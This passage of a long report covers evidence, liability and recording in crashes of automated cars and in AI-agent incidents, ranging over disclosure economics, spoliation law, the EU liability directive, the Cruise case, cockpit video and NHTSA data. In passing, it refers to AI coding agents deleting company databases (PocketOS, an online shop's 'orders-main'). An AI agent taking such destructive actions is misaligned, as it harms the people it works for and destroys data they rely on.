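Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but can't misstate them. The buyer assumes that the salesman withholds only very unfavourable information, so the salesman does best by revealing everything. This holds only if the buyer can detect that something has been withheld. Milgrom suggests that such models also apply to courtroom battles.

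Outsiders often can't tell whether a company has a record it hasn't produced. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would affect their company's share price. According to *With a Grain of Salt* (2023), Dye's key insight was that managers who have information can pretend to have none, because the market doesn't know whether they received any. Investors then can't treat silence as proof of the worst. Similarly, a carmaker that has a snapshot from a car can claim the car never sent one.

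The invented crashes show how much accidental losses can hide deliberate deletion. Suppose the system causes 20 of 100 crashes, and accidents such as fires and failed uploads destroy 10 percent of records, whoever was at fault. The maker deletes any surviving records of the crashes its system caused, so all 20 records are missing. Accidents destroy 8 of the other 80. The court sees 28 missing records, of which 20 (71 percent) would have shown system fault.

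If the court charges the maker 71 percent of the loss whenever a record is missing, deletion still saves the maker $2.9 million. If accidents destroyed only 1 percent of records, the maker's share would rise to 96 percent and the saving would fall to about $0.4 million. If accidents destroyed half, the share would be one third, as in the original model. More reliable storage therefore preserves evidence and also discourages deletion, because the court is less likely to believe that a missing record was lost by accident. This matches the result in *With a Grain of Salt* that managers disclose more when they are more likely to have information.

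Honest makers pay for this uncertainty, because in each of the eight accidental losses a maker would owe $7.1 million for a crash its system didn't cause. Those payments add up to exactly what the deleting makers save. So an honest maker has a selfish reason to want signed receipts and outside copies, which would help it prove that a loss was accidental.

Courts are often less suspicious than these theories recommend. In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) examined 24 proceedings in which someone sought the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence. Courts declined to order disclosure in 21. The researchers describe a Catch-22 in which a party has to justify its request using information that only the other side has. The courts that refused did not treat secrecy as an admission, though source code differs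 from a crash recording and a court may have good reasons to protect it.

A company or government can also argue that its records are irrelevant because a person made the final decision. Canada's government defended its visa-processing software this way, and the court refused an applicant access to the officers' working notes. Officials deleted the software's spreadsheets daily, so those no longer existed. But the argument can backfire. UnitedHealth, an American health insurer, said that an algorithm only guided decisions about care after a hospital stay. Its policies promised that physicians would make those decisions, so patients could sue for breach of contract by alleging that the algorithm had made them instead.

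Higher damages may not fix the problem either. *Damages and Materiality* (Gietzmann and Ostaszewski, 2024) discusses a 2017 result by Dye in which raising the damages for concealment makes sellers disclose less. Buyers who expect compensation worry less about what a silent seller may be hiding, so they pay more and silence becomes more profitable. In the paper's own model, which follows a company over time, high enough damages can instead make the company switch to disclosing everything. Dye's result probably matters little after a crash, because an injured pedestrian isn't buying anything from the maker.

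### Lost evidence in US courts

Lawyers use the term spoliation for losing or destroying evidence that a party should have kept. In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs the loss of electronic evidence. According to EDRM's *Rule 37*, which reproduces the 2015 revision and the drafting committee's notes, the rule applies only if:

- the party should have preserved the information because a lawsuit was under way or reasonably foreseeable
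- the party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it
- the information was lost as a result
- further requests for evidence can't restore or replace it.

If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm. The judge can exclude related evidence or let both sides tell the jury what happened to the data. The judge can impose the harshest measures only after finding that the party that lost the information intended to deprive its opponent of it. These measures include ending the case in the opponent's favour and presuming that the lost information was unfavourable to the party that lost it (an adverse inference).

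The committee required intent because someone who destroys a recording to keep it out of court presumably expects it to be damaging. Negligence, even gross negligence, does not support the same inference, since the lost recording may have helped the person who lost it. Some courts had allowed an adverse inference for negligence, which the committee expressly rejected.

This protects honest makers from paying for accidental losses, but it also keeps s below 1 in most cases. Proving intent usually requires evidence from inside the company that lost the data, and the Key Largo plaintiffs couldn't prove it even with a Tesla engineer's testimony.

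The duty to preserve evidence begins when a lawsuit becomes foreseeable. A fatal crash makes one foreseeable at once, so a maker that receives the snapshot probably has to preserve it from that day. When an AI agent damages a database, weeks may pass before anyone notices, and the log may have expired. The rule doesn't cover information lost before the duty arose, and it doesn't require anyone to make a recording. A company that sets a short retention period long before any dispute is much safer than one that deletes the same log afterwards, but once a lawsuit is foreseeable, it may have to suspend its routine deletion.

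The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft shows how hard it can be to assign blame for lost evidence. OpenAI had given the newspaper's lawyers two virtual machines on which to search its training data for copied articles. According to Cen and colleagues, one machine lost its stored programs and search results after the Times had spent more than 150 hours gathering evidence. The Times blamed OpenAI's engineers, and OpenAI blamed improper handling of the machine. OpenAI later agreed to do more of the searching itself, which made sense whoever was at fault, because the underlying data still existed and OpenAI knew it best.

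### The European presumption

The European Union's new product liability law, *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), puts more pressure on companies to disclose evidence. An injured person who presents a plausible claim can ask a court to order the maker to hand over relevant evidence. If the maker doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The claimant doesn't have to prove bad faith, but the maker can rebut the presumption.

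In the model, this moves s towards 1 for a maker that withholds a record. However, s doesn't quite reach 1, because the claimant still has to prove the damage and connect it to the defect. The court presumes that connection too if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with the defect.

CMS, a law firm, expects that the presumption may tempt manufacturers to hand over far too much evidence. The directive guards against this by letting courts require evidence in an accessible and understandable form. A manufacturer might then have to explain a snapshot as well as supply it, which would have saved the Key Largo plaintiffs a lot of work.

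The presumption has a gap, however, because the duty to disclose covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", and a maker can argue that a deleted snapshot no longer is. A maker that destroyed a record might then fare better under the directive than one that kept it and refused to release it. Two other provisions narrow the gap. A court should presume a defect if the product lacks logging equipment that the law requires. It must also ease the burden of proof when technical complexity makes a claim excessively difficult to prove, provided the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely.

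The directive also changes how useful a recording of the operator is to the maker. If a defective car and a careless driver together injure a pedestrian, the driver's fault does not reduce what the maker owes the pedestrian, though the maker may be able to recover some of the money from the driver under national law. Under such a rule, the 67 percent of fault that the Key Largo jury assigned to the driver would not have reduced Tesla's liability for compensation. But if the driver is the injured person, the driver's own fault can reduce the award, so the cabin video is still useful to the maker.

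EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers only products sold or put into service from that date. Companies can't use it to recover their losses, so it would not have helped PocketOS.

### What withholding cost Cruise

Companies also withhold evidence from regulators. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It failed to detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

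The next morning, Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA on a video call without mentioning the dragging. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California says in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that they tried to show a video of it, but technical problems prevented that part from playing. Cruise's written report that afternoon also left out the dragging, although the company gave NHTSA the full video the same day. A second report ten days after the crash omitted the dragging too. Cruise disclosed it in an updated report the following month, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter.

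Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) describes an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which found that Cruise's leaders and employees had not intentionally misled regulators. The firm blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude toward officials. Some employees had known that the robotaxi dragged the pedestrian but had not told the colleagues who briefed regulators. Those colleagues learned of it while showing the video, and still didn't point it out.

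In November 2024 Cruise admitted to a federal charge of providing a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, and prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years if the company met certain conditions. NHTSA had already imposed a civil penalty of $1.5 million.

The fines totaled $2 million, which is small for a company of that size, but the other consequences were much worse. By the end of October 2023, regulators had accused Cruise of withholding information and California had withdrawn the company's permit for driverless cars, according to Fortune (2024). Cruise then stopped driverless operations across the country and recalled all 950 of its cars, as Chapman reported in *NHTSA* (2024). In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business.

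Not all of that resulted from concealment. California's regulators also said that the cars were dangerous, and General Motors cited the cost of expansion and growing competition. Still, the case shows that a regulator can threaten a company with far more than a fine when the company needs its permission to operate. Courts don't have that power over a company that sells driver assistance to private owners, which has less to fear because it has no permit to lose.

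The omission was also a poor gamble. NHTSA already had the video, so detection was almost certain, and when d is close to 1 in the model, a penalty of only $6.7 million makes deletion unprofitable. This supports Quinn Emanuel's account of a badly run company, though people under pressure also take bad gambles deliberately.

### Paying without deciding who erred

The arguments for recording both sides and for outside custody, like the worry about blaming operators, rest on the assumption that someone has to establish who made the mistake. Some laws avoid much of that dispute by specifying in advance who is responsible for a crash.

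Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how the car drives while an authorised self-driving feature is on. The protection ends if the car signals that person to take over and the time allowed runs out. Under an earlier British law, from 2018, the insurer of a car that was driving itself compensates the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

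California has taken a similar approach to traffic offences. According to Greenberg Traurig, police there have been able since July 2026 to issue a notice to the manufacturer or operating company when a car breaks a traffic law with its automated driving system on. Some companies have volunteered to take responsibility. Volvo promised in 2015 to accept full liability whenever its cars were driving themselves.

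Lawmakers could go further and adopt strict liability, under which the maker pays for harm its product causes even if it took all reasonable care. The EU's directive already imposes strict liability, but the claimant still has to prove a defect. The strongest version would make the maker pay for harm whenever its system was driving, even without proof of a defect.

Under that version, the maker in the model owes $10 million for every crash with the system on. It gains nothing in court by deleting a snapshot that shows what the car failed to detect. It has a good reason to keep the snapshot, because the data could help it prevent crashes it would otherwise have to pay for. Victims would also get paid sooner, without hiring a hacker to examine the wreck.

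But whether the system was on would then decide who pays the whole $10 million. A maker that could make a system fault look like manual driving would save all of it, compared with the $6.67 million it would save by losing the record in the original model. The maker would therefore have a stronger incentive to tamper, but the record to protect would be much smaller. A car could send it to its insurer as a short signed message every time control changed.

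The law would also have to define "on". A manufacturer should not escape liability because its system handed over control a second before impact, so the rule should count a system as on if it was running within a set period before the crash, like the 30 seconds that NHTSA uses for crash reports. The rule also has to cover drivers who override the system. If liability depended only on whether the system was on, Tesla would have been liable for the Katy crash, which the driver may have caused.

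Katy also involved driver assistance, which these British and Californian rules don't cover. Extending them to Level 2 would make the maker pay even when a driver ignored the road, and could weaken the driver's reason to watch it. A compromise would be to compensate the victim first and let the driver's insurer and the maker argue about fault afterwards. The insurer and the maker would still need the records, but the victim would be paid without waiting for them.

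Settling who pays does not remove every reason to hide a record. The Cruise car had no driver, and nobody disputed that its system was on, but the company still left the worst part out of its reports. It had its permit and reputation to protect. Makers also face recalls, prosecution and, in the United States, punitive damages, which can all depend on what the system did and what the company knew.

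AI coding agents would be harder to fit into such a scheme. An agent and a programmer can work on the same database in the same minute with the same password, so applying the law would require finding out who sent each command, and the database's own records may not show that.

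## What recording costs in privacy

Settling a rare dispute can mean recording many people who never have one. A camera that records continuously keeps a driver's whole shift, including lunch and any phone calls home. A recorder that saves only the twenty seconds around a crash keeps 1/1,440 of an eight-hour shift with a crash in it, and nothing from other shifts.

Suppose a fleet's 1,000 drivers each work 230 eight-hour shifts a year and have 50 crashes in total. Continuous recording would produce 1.84 million hours of video, while keeping only a twenty-second window for each crash would produce about 17 minutes.

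Investigators could explain some crashes from those 17 minutes but would lack important evidence about others. In Tempe, the cabin video covered all 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. A twenty-second window would have caught Vasquez's last look away from the road and probably one or two more, but it would not have shown that she had been looking down for a third of the trip. The NTSB would have had less reason to ask why Uber's supervisors hadn't noticed.

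### Europe's limits on driver monitoring

European Union law favours privacy. Regulation 2019/2144 requires new cars to have systems that warn drowsy and distracted drivers, but these systems may not continuously record or keep any data beyond what they need for that purpose. They must keep the data within a closed loop, delete it immediately after processing, and never make it available to third parties.

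More detailed rules limit what the systems may learn about the driver. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021), the drowsiness warning must normally work without biometric information such as facial recognition. This is fairly easy because the system can judge drowsiness from steering, for example when small corrections become rarer and large, sudden ones more common. Judging where a driver is looking generally takes a camera. A text from the Council of the European Union contains the distraction rules, which allow the system to use camera data but not to identify the person.

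A camera can therefore track a driver's eyes up to a fatal crash and leave no footage. In the San Antonio crash, gaze data helped the NTSB conclude that the car's infotainment system had distracted the driver. If that data had come from a warning system covered by the EU rule, the car would have deleted it. The event data recorder might still have shown that the warning system was on, but not where the driver was looking.

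The rule also limits what a court can infer from missing footage. The EU's product liability directive puts pressure on makers that withhold evidence, but a court can hardly fault a maker whose car deleted data as the law required.

Because the rule applies to the warning systems, a haulage company could presumably still fit a separate camera that saves footage, subject to general data protection law. Similar limits may spread beyond Europe. In March 2026, the United Nations forum on vehicle rules discussed a draft regulation on drowsiness warnings that follows the EU's, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System* (2026).

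Choosing warnings over footage is sensible if the main aim is to prevent crashes, because a warning, unlike footage, can save a pedestrian's life. But few disputes about what the driver was doing can be settled this way.

### Misuse of the footage

Stecklow, Cunningham and Jin (2023) interviewed nine former Tesla employees for the Reuters investigation *Tesla workers shared sensitive images recorded by customer cars*. According to these employees, groups of workers shared videos and images from customers' cars on an internal messaging system between 2019 and 2022, although Tesla tells customers that their privacy is enormously important to it. Mollman (2023), in *A Tesla owner is suing the carmaker for alleged privacy violations*, mentions images from inside customers' garages and one of a naked man approaching a car.

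Reuters contacted more than 300 former employees who had helped develop Tesla's self-driving system, and more than a dozen agreed to answer questions anonymously, according to Silicon UK's *Tesla Staff Shared Sensitive Customer Images*. Their accounts are good evidence that staff shared sensitive customer images, but they can't show how common this was.

The day after the report appeared, a Tesla owner filed a proposed class action. The following week, two US senators asked Elon Musk whether executives had known about the sharing and what they had done to stop it (Markey and Blumenthal, 2023, *Letter to Tesla on vehicle camera recordings*).

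Outward-facing cameras presumably recorded the garages and the naked man, so the people in such images may not be customers. Passers-by have no say in being recorded, whereas a car owner can at least read the privacy settings. The episode also strengthens the case for storing crash recordings with an independent repository instead of the carmaker, though the repository would have curious employees too. Whoever holds the footage should log who opens each file and let the people filmed see that log.

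Drivers who are filmed at work usually have less choice than car owners. A Tesla owner can leave data sharing off, but a delivery driver who objects to the employer's camera may have to find another job. Employers can also use the footage for much more than investigating crashes. Uber dismissed some of the test-car operators its cabin cameras caught using their phones, and few people would object to that, given the danger. But the same camera could show a manager how long a driver spent in a lay-by, or whom the driver was talking to.

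### Cameras in the cockpit

Airline pilots have resisted a similar camera for 25 years. Commercial airliners must record flight data and cockpit sound, but not video. In 2000 the NTSB's chairman, Jim Hall, urged the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, to require cockpit image recorders. The Jakarta Post's *Air India crash rekindles debate over cockpit video recorders* (2025) traces his request to the 1999 crash of EgyptAir Flight 990, which killed all 217 people on board. The NTSB's 2002 report attributed that crash to the relief first officer's control inputs but did not determine why he made them.

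The NTSB made a similar request after Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 had disappeared and investigators had struggled to find the wreckage of Air France Flight 447. It wanted cameras to record the last two hours in the cockpit, according to AVweb's *NTSB Recommends Cockpit Cameras on Airlines*. The NTSB has also said that video would have been extremely helpful in establishing what the crews did in crashes in Texas, Indonesia and Ethiopia.

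The main US pilots' union, the Air Line Pilots Association, calls cockpit video an invasion of privacy. According to FlightGlobal, it also says that the images are "imprecise" and that investigators already have the tools they need. AVweb reports that the union also objects that cameras could divert limited resources from better safety measures. The FAA encourages voluntary use of the cameras but told FlightGlobal that nobody has adequately addressed the privacy and security concerns.

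The objection that video is imprecise looks weak. In 2005 the FAA and the NTSB tested a video system on a small aircraft. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Recommendation A03-08* (2026), investigators could read more than 50 measurements from the images that were equivalent to those on the flight data recorder, although the test also exposed several weaknesses. On a large airliner, which already has a flight data recorder, a camera is useful mainly for showing what no sensor measures, such as whose hand moved a switch.

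The pilots' concern about privacy is harder to dismiss. Within days of the Tempe crash, television channels were replaying the cabin video. Pilots who die in a crash can't explain what such a video shows them doing, and their families would have to watch it.

### Air India Flight 171

On 12 June 2025, a Boeing 787 bound for London crashed 32 seconds after taking off from Ahmedabad, India. The crash killed 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground, according to India TV News' *Pilot error or electronic failure* (2026). The Week's *One year of Air India tragedy* (2026) reports that the cockpit's fuel control switches moved to "CUTOFF" and the engines failed. An attempt to restart them came too late.

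Like the accelerator data from Katy, the reading records a control's position but not what put it there. A pilot might have moved the switches deliberately or by mistake, or a fault might have produced the reading without anyone touching them. A clear video would probably show whether a hand had moved them, and whose, but it might not show whether the pilot meant to do it.

Video could therefore clear a pilot as well as incriminate one. Anthony Brickhouse, an aviation safety expert, favours cockpit cameras but thinks pilots have real concerns about them. He told The Jakarta Post that video from the flight "would have answered lots of questions". Willie Walsh, head of the airlines' trade association IATA, made a similar point, according to Mexico Business News' *IATA Backs Cockpit Cameras After Air India Crash Report*.

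Meanwhile, suspicion fell on the crew. The Air Current quotes an Indian pilots' association denouncing the "reckless and unfounded insinuation of pilot suicide". The Air Current also predicted that without video the investigation would take longer and reach less certain conclusions. So far it has been right about the time. *Ahmedabad Air India crash probe in final stages* (Mohanty, 2026) reports that on 18 November 2026 the Indian government told the Supreme Court that the investigation was in its final stages. *Air India AI 171 Crash* (Mehta) reports that the government asked for another two to three weeks. But the lack of video explains only part of the delay, since investigators were also waiting for an analysis of the engines.

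The father of one of the dead pilots in this case is among those asking the court for an independent investigation. According to The Pioneer's *Final report of AAIB in Ahmedabad plane crash to be filed* (2026), India's investigators replied that an "absolute statutory prohibition" prevents them from disclosing cockpit sound or image recordings to the public or to any outside committee. Such a rule answers many of the pilots' objections to cameras, but it also means that a family defending a pilot's reputation has to trust the official account of what the recordings contain.

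### Private data in agent logs

An agent log can be more revealing than video of the person using the agent. Investigators may need to see the files and messages the agent read, but these are also the entries most likely to contain other people's data. If the online shop's agent had opened the "orders-main" database before deleting it, the log might contain customers' names and addresses. A full log of the PocketOS session would probably include the access token that let the agent delete the company's data, so anyone who stole the log could have used the token too.

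Companies concerned about privacy can avoid leaving such a log with the AI's maker. OpenAI offers some business customers an arrangement called Zero Data Retention, under which it does not log what they send to the model or what the model returns. If an agent working under that arrangement deletes a database, the only full record will be whatever the customer kept.

### The order to keep ChatGPT conversations

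In the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, a duty to preserve evidence conflicted with a promise to delete data. The Times and other publishers wanted ChatGPT conversations as evidence of how often the chatbot reproduced their articles. OpenAI had promised to erase deleted chats within 30 days, but on 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted".

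According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order to preserve user data covered free accounts, most paid personal and small-team accounts, and developers without a Zero Data Retention agreement. A person who deleted a chat about a divorce that June could not rely on OpenAI to erase it by July, although the lawsuit had nothing to do with them. OpenAI kept the data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access.

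The parties later agreed to end OpenAI's duty to keep new data as of 26 September. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still requires OpenAI to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI must also keep new conversations from accounts linked to websites that the publishers had named.

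The publishers also asked for 120 million older conversations and accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million as a first step. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that OpenAI drew the sample at random from conversations dated December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI then proposed to run its own search of the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers. Judge Wang refused, and in January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision and rejected OpenAI's privacy objection, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

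OpenAI's proposal would have exposed far fewer users, but the publishers would have had to trust their opponent to find the evidence against itself. A search by a neutral expert might have avoided both problems. Distrust of the party that keeps the records reduces privacy, because it gives the other side a reason to demand all of them.

Removing personal details from a record helps only if the record remains usable as evidence. OpenAI had agreed to strip identifying information from the conversations. In a motion for sanctions, the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) say that the version OpenAI delivered in December 2025 contained more than 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool. The judge calculated that this was more than a thousand per conversation and called the data "unusable". In January, OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions. A similar tool might remove the database's name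 from an agent log, so that the log would show a delete command but not its target.

ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog on AI copyright cases, reports that in March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million conversations and to work out with the publishers how to remove users' identities. The News Plaintiffs argue that OpenAI exaggerated the difficulty of searching its logs and kept deleting conversations after the May 2025 order. They say these deletions forced OpenAI to replace more than a million conversations in the sample. OpenAI accused them of trying to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026).

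Both sides in the dispute over OpenAI's conduct stood to gain from how they described privacy. A company can sincerely want to protect its users and also benefit when the evidence against it disappears. Courts should ask whether a less intrusive method would preserve the same evidence, which they can do without deciding the company's motive.

### Ways to record less

A recorder can continuously overwrite its data and save only the moments around an event. The choice of trigger matters as much as the length of the window. A recorder triggered by the airbags may save nothing when the car hits a pedestrian, while one triggered by every hard stop will save many clips of ordinary driving. A twenty-second window is also too short. A three-minute window is only 1/160 of an eight-hour shift, and it would have shown all 23 times Vasquez looked down in the last three minutes. But it would have missed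 the rest of the trip and any earlier shifts that might have shown a habit.

The software could save an AI agent's session whenever the agent runs a command that deletes data. That would have covered the PocketOS deletion. It would miss damage from a command that looked harmless, such as one that changed a price. If the software started saving only after the command ran, it might also be too late to recover what the agent had read.

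Another option is to store measurements instead of images. A car could record the direction of the driver's gaze ten times a second and discard the pictures, so that no employee could pass them around. But nobody could check the software's interpretation. In Tempe, the argument over whether Vasquez was watching television or reading work messages depended partly on the colour of a phone case, and a file of gaze angles would have shown only that she was looking down. Images can't be reconstructed from measurements, although people can take measurements from stored images later, as the cockpit test showed. Measurements also don't fully protect a worker, because a manager could use the 288,000 gaze readings from a single shift to rank drivers by how often they looked away.

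Encryption can keep anyone from viewing full footage until a dispute arises. The recorder locks the file with a key and splits the key between two parties, perhaps the operator's union and a court, so that neither can open it alone. This prevents casual viewing, but it also lets either party block access. If the operator personally holds half of the key, they could deliberately lose it when they expect the footage to be damaging, or it might be lost in a crash.

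Splitting the key among three parties, so that any two can open the file, reduces this risk. One method uses a straight line whose value at *x* = 0 is the key. If the key is 7 and the line is *y* = 7 + 3*x*, the parties could receive the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two points determine the line and therefore the key, but infinitely many lines pass through a single point. Real systems use much larger numbers and a special kind of arithmetic so that one point reveals nothing. The operator can no longer block access alone, but two parties could still open the file without the third's consent. Splitting the key also prevents supervisors from reviewing footage to catch dangerous habits before a crash.

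Deleting data after a fixed period limits how much a thief or a curious employee can find, but it hurts people who discover harm late. If a maker deletes agent logs after 30 days, a company that notices missing records on day 31 has lost its best evidence. Germany's law on handover data sets a longer period for recordings of known accidents, which helps with crashes but not with damage that nobody has noticed. A court can also suspend a deletion schedule, as ChatGPT users learned, so companies that promise deletion should clearly state that exception.

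Finally, an employer could agree not to use recordings for discipline. Operators might then accept a camera they would otherwise cover or switch off. But a complete ban would have stopped Uber from dismissing test-car operators caught on their phones, and could leave a dangerous operator on the road. A narrower ban could rule out punishment for minor lapses while letting the employer retrain people or take them off dangerous work. Neither ban would bind a prosecutor unless it were written into law. A law that kept the footage out of criminal trials should still let the accused use it, because otherwise someone like Vasquez could lose their best defence.

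## What collections of incidents show

The Tempe, Key Largo and Katy cases are poor guides to how often operators or systems fail. They drew attention because somebody died and the parties disagreed about why, and investigators could reconstruct them because unusually good records survived. The PocketOS deletion is well known because the company's founder published an account of it. Crashes that a driver narrowly prevented rarely become well known. Finding out what usually happens requires a large collection of incidents. For cars, the main collection comes from a US reporting rule.

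### The Standing General Order

NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automation since 2021. The current version of the rule, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), lists the carmakers, software developers and robotaxi companies that must report. Drivers and independent dealers do not have to. Listed companies must report even unverified allegations they learn of from lawsuits or news stories.

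A crash counts if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended, or if someone tried and failed to switch it on during that period. Companies must report a Level 2 crash only if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. The thresholds for automated driving are lower, so companies must also report some crashes that caused only property damage.

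A report under the 30-second rule shows that the system was recently on, but not that it contributed to the crash. At 30 mph a car travels a quarter of a mile in 30 seconds, so a driver could switch the system off, pass through a junction and then cause a crash while driving manually.

The 2025 amendment took effect on 16 June. It extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes to five days, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. Companies no longer have to file routine updates when they have learned nothing new. They can also ask NHTSA to withhold from the public the three fields most useful for dividing blame between the driver and the system: the software version, whether the car was within the conditions the system was designed for, and the narrative of the crash.

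Electrek counts nearly 4,000 Tesla driver-assistance crashes in the data. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the monthly total reached a record 207 in May 2026 and then 236 in July, four of them fatal. For automated driving, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reduces 3,773 filings to 2,450 separate crashes on public roads up to August 2026. Neither total can be turned into a crash rate, because companies don't have to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles drive. More driving with the system on would produce more crashes even if the software were improving.

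### A stop sign in New Jersey

On 6 July 2025 a Tesla Model 3 failed to stop at a stop sign in Buena Vista Township, New Jersey, and hit a Honda Civic that was turning left. The Civic's driver, Stephen Field, 82, died. Local news reports didn't mention driver assistance.

In September 2026, Electrek's *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* matched a fatal crash to a federal record. The record was the only one listed for a fatal Tesla crash in that township in the month of the crash, and its time was within three minutes of the time police gave. Tesla had marked its system "Verified Engaged", which Electrek takes to mean that the company had checked its own data. Tesla also reported that it had data from the event data recorder and data transmitted by the car. It withheld all three fields that it was allowed to withhold.

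The public therefore doesn't know whether the driver was using Full Self-Driving, which is supposed to handle stop signs, or basic Autopilot, which isn't. Electrek considers Full Self-Driving more likely but has also documented drivers using Autopilot on roads with intersections. The public record also doesn't show whether the driver was pressing the accelerator, as in Katy. Under the 30-second rule, "engaged" doesn't establish that the system was still on when the car reached the sign, so Electrek goes slightly too far in treating the system as active in the crash.

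Tesla did disclose a pre-crash speed of 4 mph. That would fit a car rolling slowly past the sign, but it is hard to reconcile with a fatal collision that set off the Tesla's airbags. Electrek suspects that the speed was recorded sometime before the impact. The withheld narrative might explain the discrepancy.

Journalists have matched other fatal crashes in the same way. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three of them in November. This work corrects the impression that the crashes involved no automation, but it can't show whether the automation was at fault.

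### The Autopilot investigation

NHTSA has access to much more evidence than journalists do. In April 2024 it closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot (EA22-002) after reviewing 956 crashes in which someone had alleged that the system was in use. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that analysts examined video, event data recorders and vehicle logs in detail for 446 crashes up to August 2022. For the 510 crashes in the following year, they relied mainly on Tesla's accounts of the crashes, with video and logs for some.

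| How NHTSA classified the crash | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 211 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 |
| Tesla lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 |
| Not enough information to decide | 131 |
| Driver apparently switched off the steering assistance by accident | 111 |
| Autopilot not fully on, or unrelated to the crash | 81 |
| Crash involved a test version of Full Self-Driving | 75 |
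| Other | 37 |

About 14 percent of the crashes remained undetermined, even though the regulator could demand data from Tesla. The table also has no row for "driver's fault" or "system's fault", and the accidental overrides show why such rows would be hard to fill. In these crashes, the driver turned the wheel enough to cancel the steering assistance, but the car kept controlling its speed. In 43 of the 55 cases NHTSA examined in detail, the crash followed in less than five seconds. The driver caused the override, but Tesla's design made it easy to misunderstand what the car was still doing.

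In NHTSA's detailed review, the Tesla hit something ahead in 143 crashes, and 109 of these had enough data to measure how long the hazard had been visible. An attentive driver could have seen it at least five seconds before impact in 59 of the 109 (54 percent), and at least ten seconds before in 19. Drivers take under three seconds on average to take over, so most would have had time to act in those 59 crashes. Across all 143 crashes, the share could be between 41 and 65 percent, depending on how many of the 34 without enough data also had a hazard visible at least five seconds before impact.

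In 135 Autopilot crashes where NHTSA could identify the driver's response, 82 percent of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and 78 percent steered that late or not at all. The sample includes only crashes, and drivers who braked early mostly avoided one, so these percentages don't show how often Autopilot users react late.

NHTSA's *EA22002 Close Resume* linked at least 13 fatal crashes to "foreseeable driver misuse". Its conclusion covered the system as well as the drivers, who were not paying enough attention but had passed Tesla's own attention checks.

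Tesla did not know about every crash, because its cars largely report one only when an airbag, seat-belt tensioner or similar device fires. Airbags deploy in 18 percent of the crashes that police record. NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that the cars had not reported to Tesla, but it doesn't say how many. Tesla's published safety figures usually count only crashes in which one of these devices fired, so they omit most ordinary crashes, whether or not Autopilot was on.

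In December 2023 Tesla recalled every model with Autopilot, accepting that the system's controls might not be enough to keep drivers supervising it. When NHTSA closed its investigation, it announced another into whether the recall had worked, according to The Washington Times (2024). In October 2025 it began investigating Full Self-Driving for running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists 58 incidents and about 2.9 million vehicles. This inquiry also uses owners' complaints, so it can include cases where a car ran a red light without hitting anyone. In 2026 NHTSA opened a special investigation into the Katy crash. Electrek reports that NHTSA is also investigating how Tesla reports its crashes.

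### Who was driving the robotaxis

Robotaxi reports should make it easier to tell human control from machine control, since a company knows whether it put a safety driver in the car. NHTSA staff read the reports of 1,493 crashes between July 2021 and June 2025 in which automated driving had been on within the 30 seconds before the crash. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026) shows who was in control at impact in the 1,437 of these crashes that involved cars and other light vehicles.

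| In control at impact | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System, with no safety driver | 5% | 14% | 70% | 84% | 89% |
| System, with a safety driver | 57% | 66% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Safety driver, after deliberately taking over | 28% | 13% | 6% | 4% | 3% |
| Safety driver, system off for another reason | 11% | 8% | 3% | 2% | 1% |
| Number of crashes | 65 | 148 | 295 | 495 | 434 |

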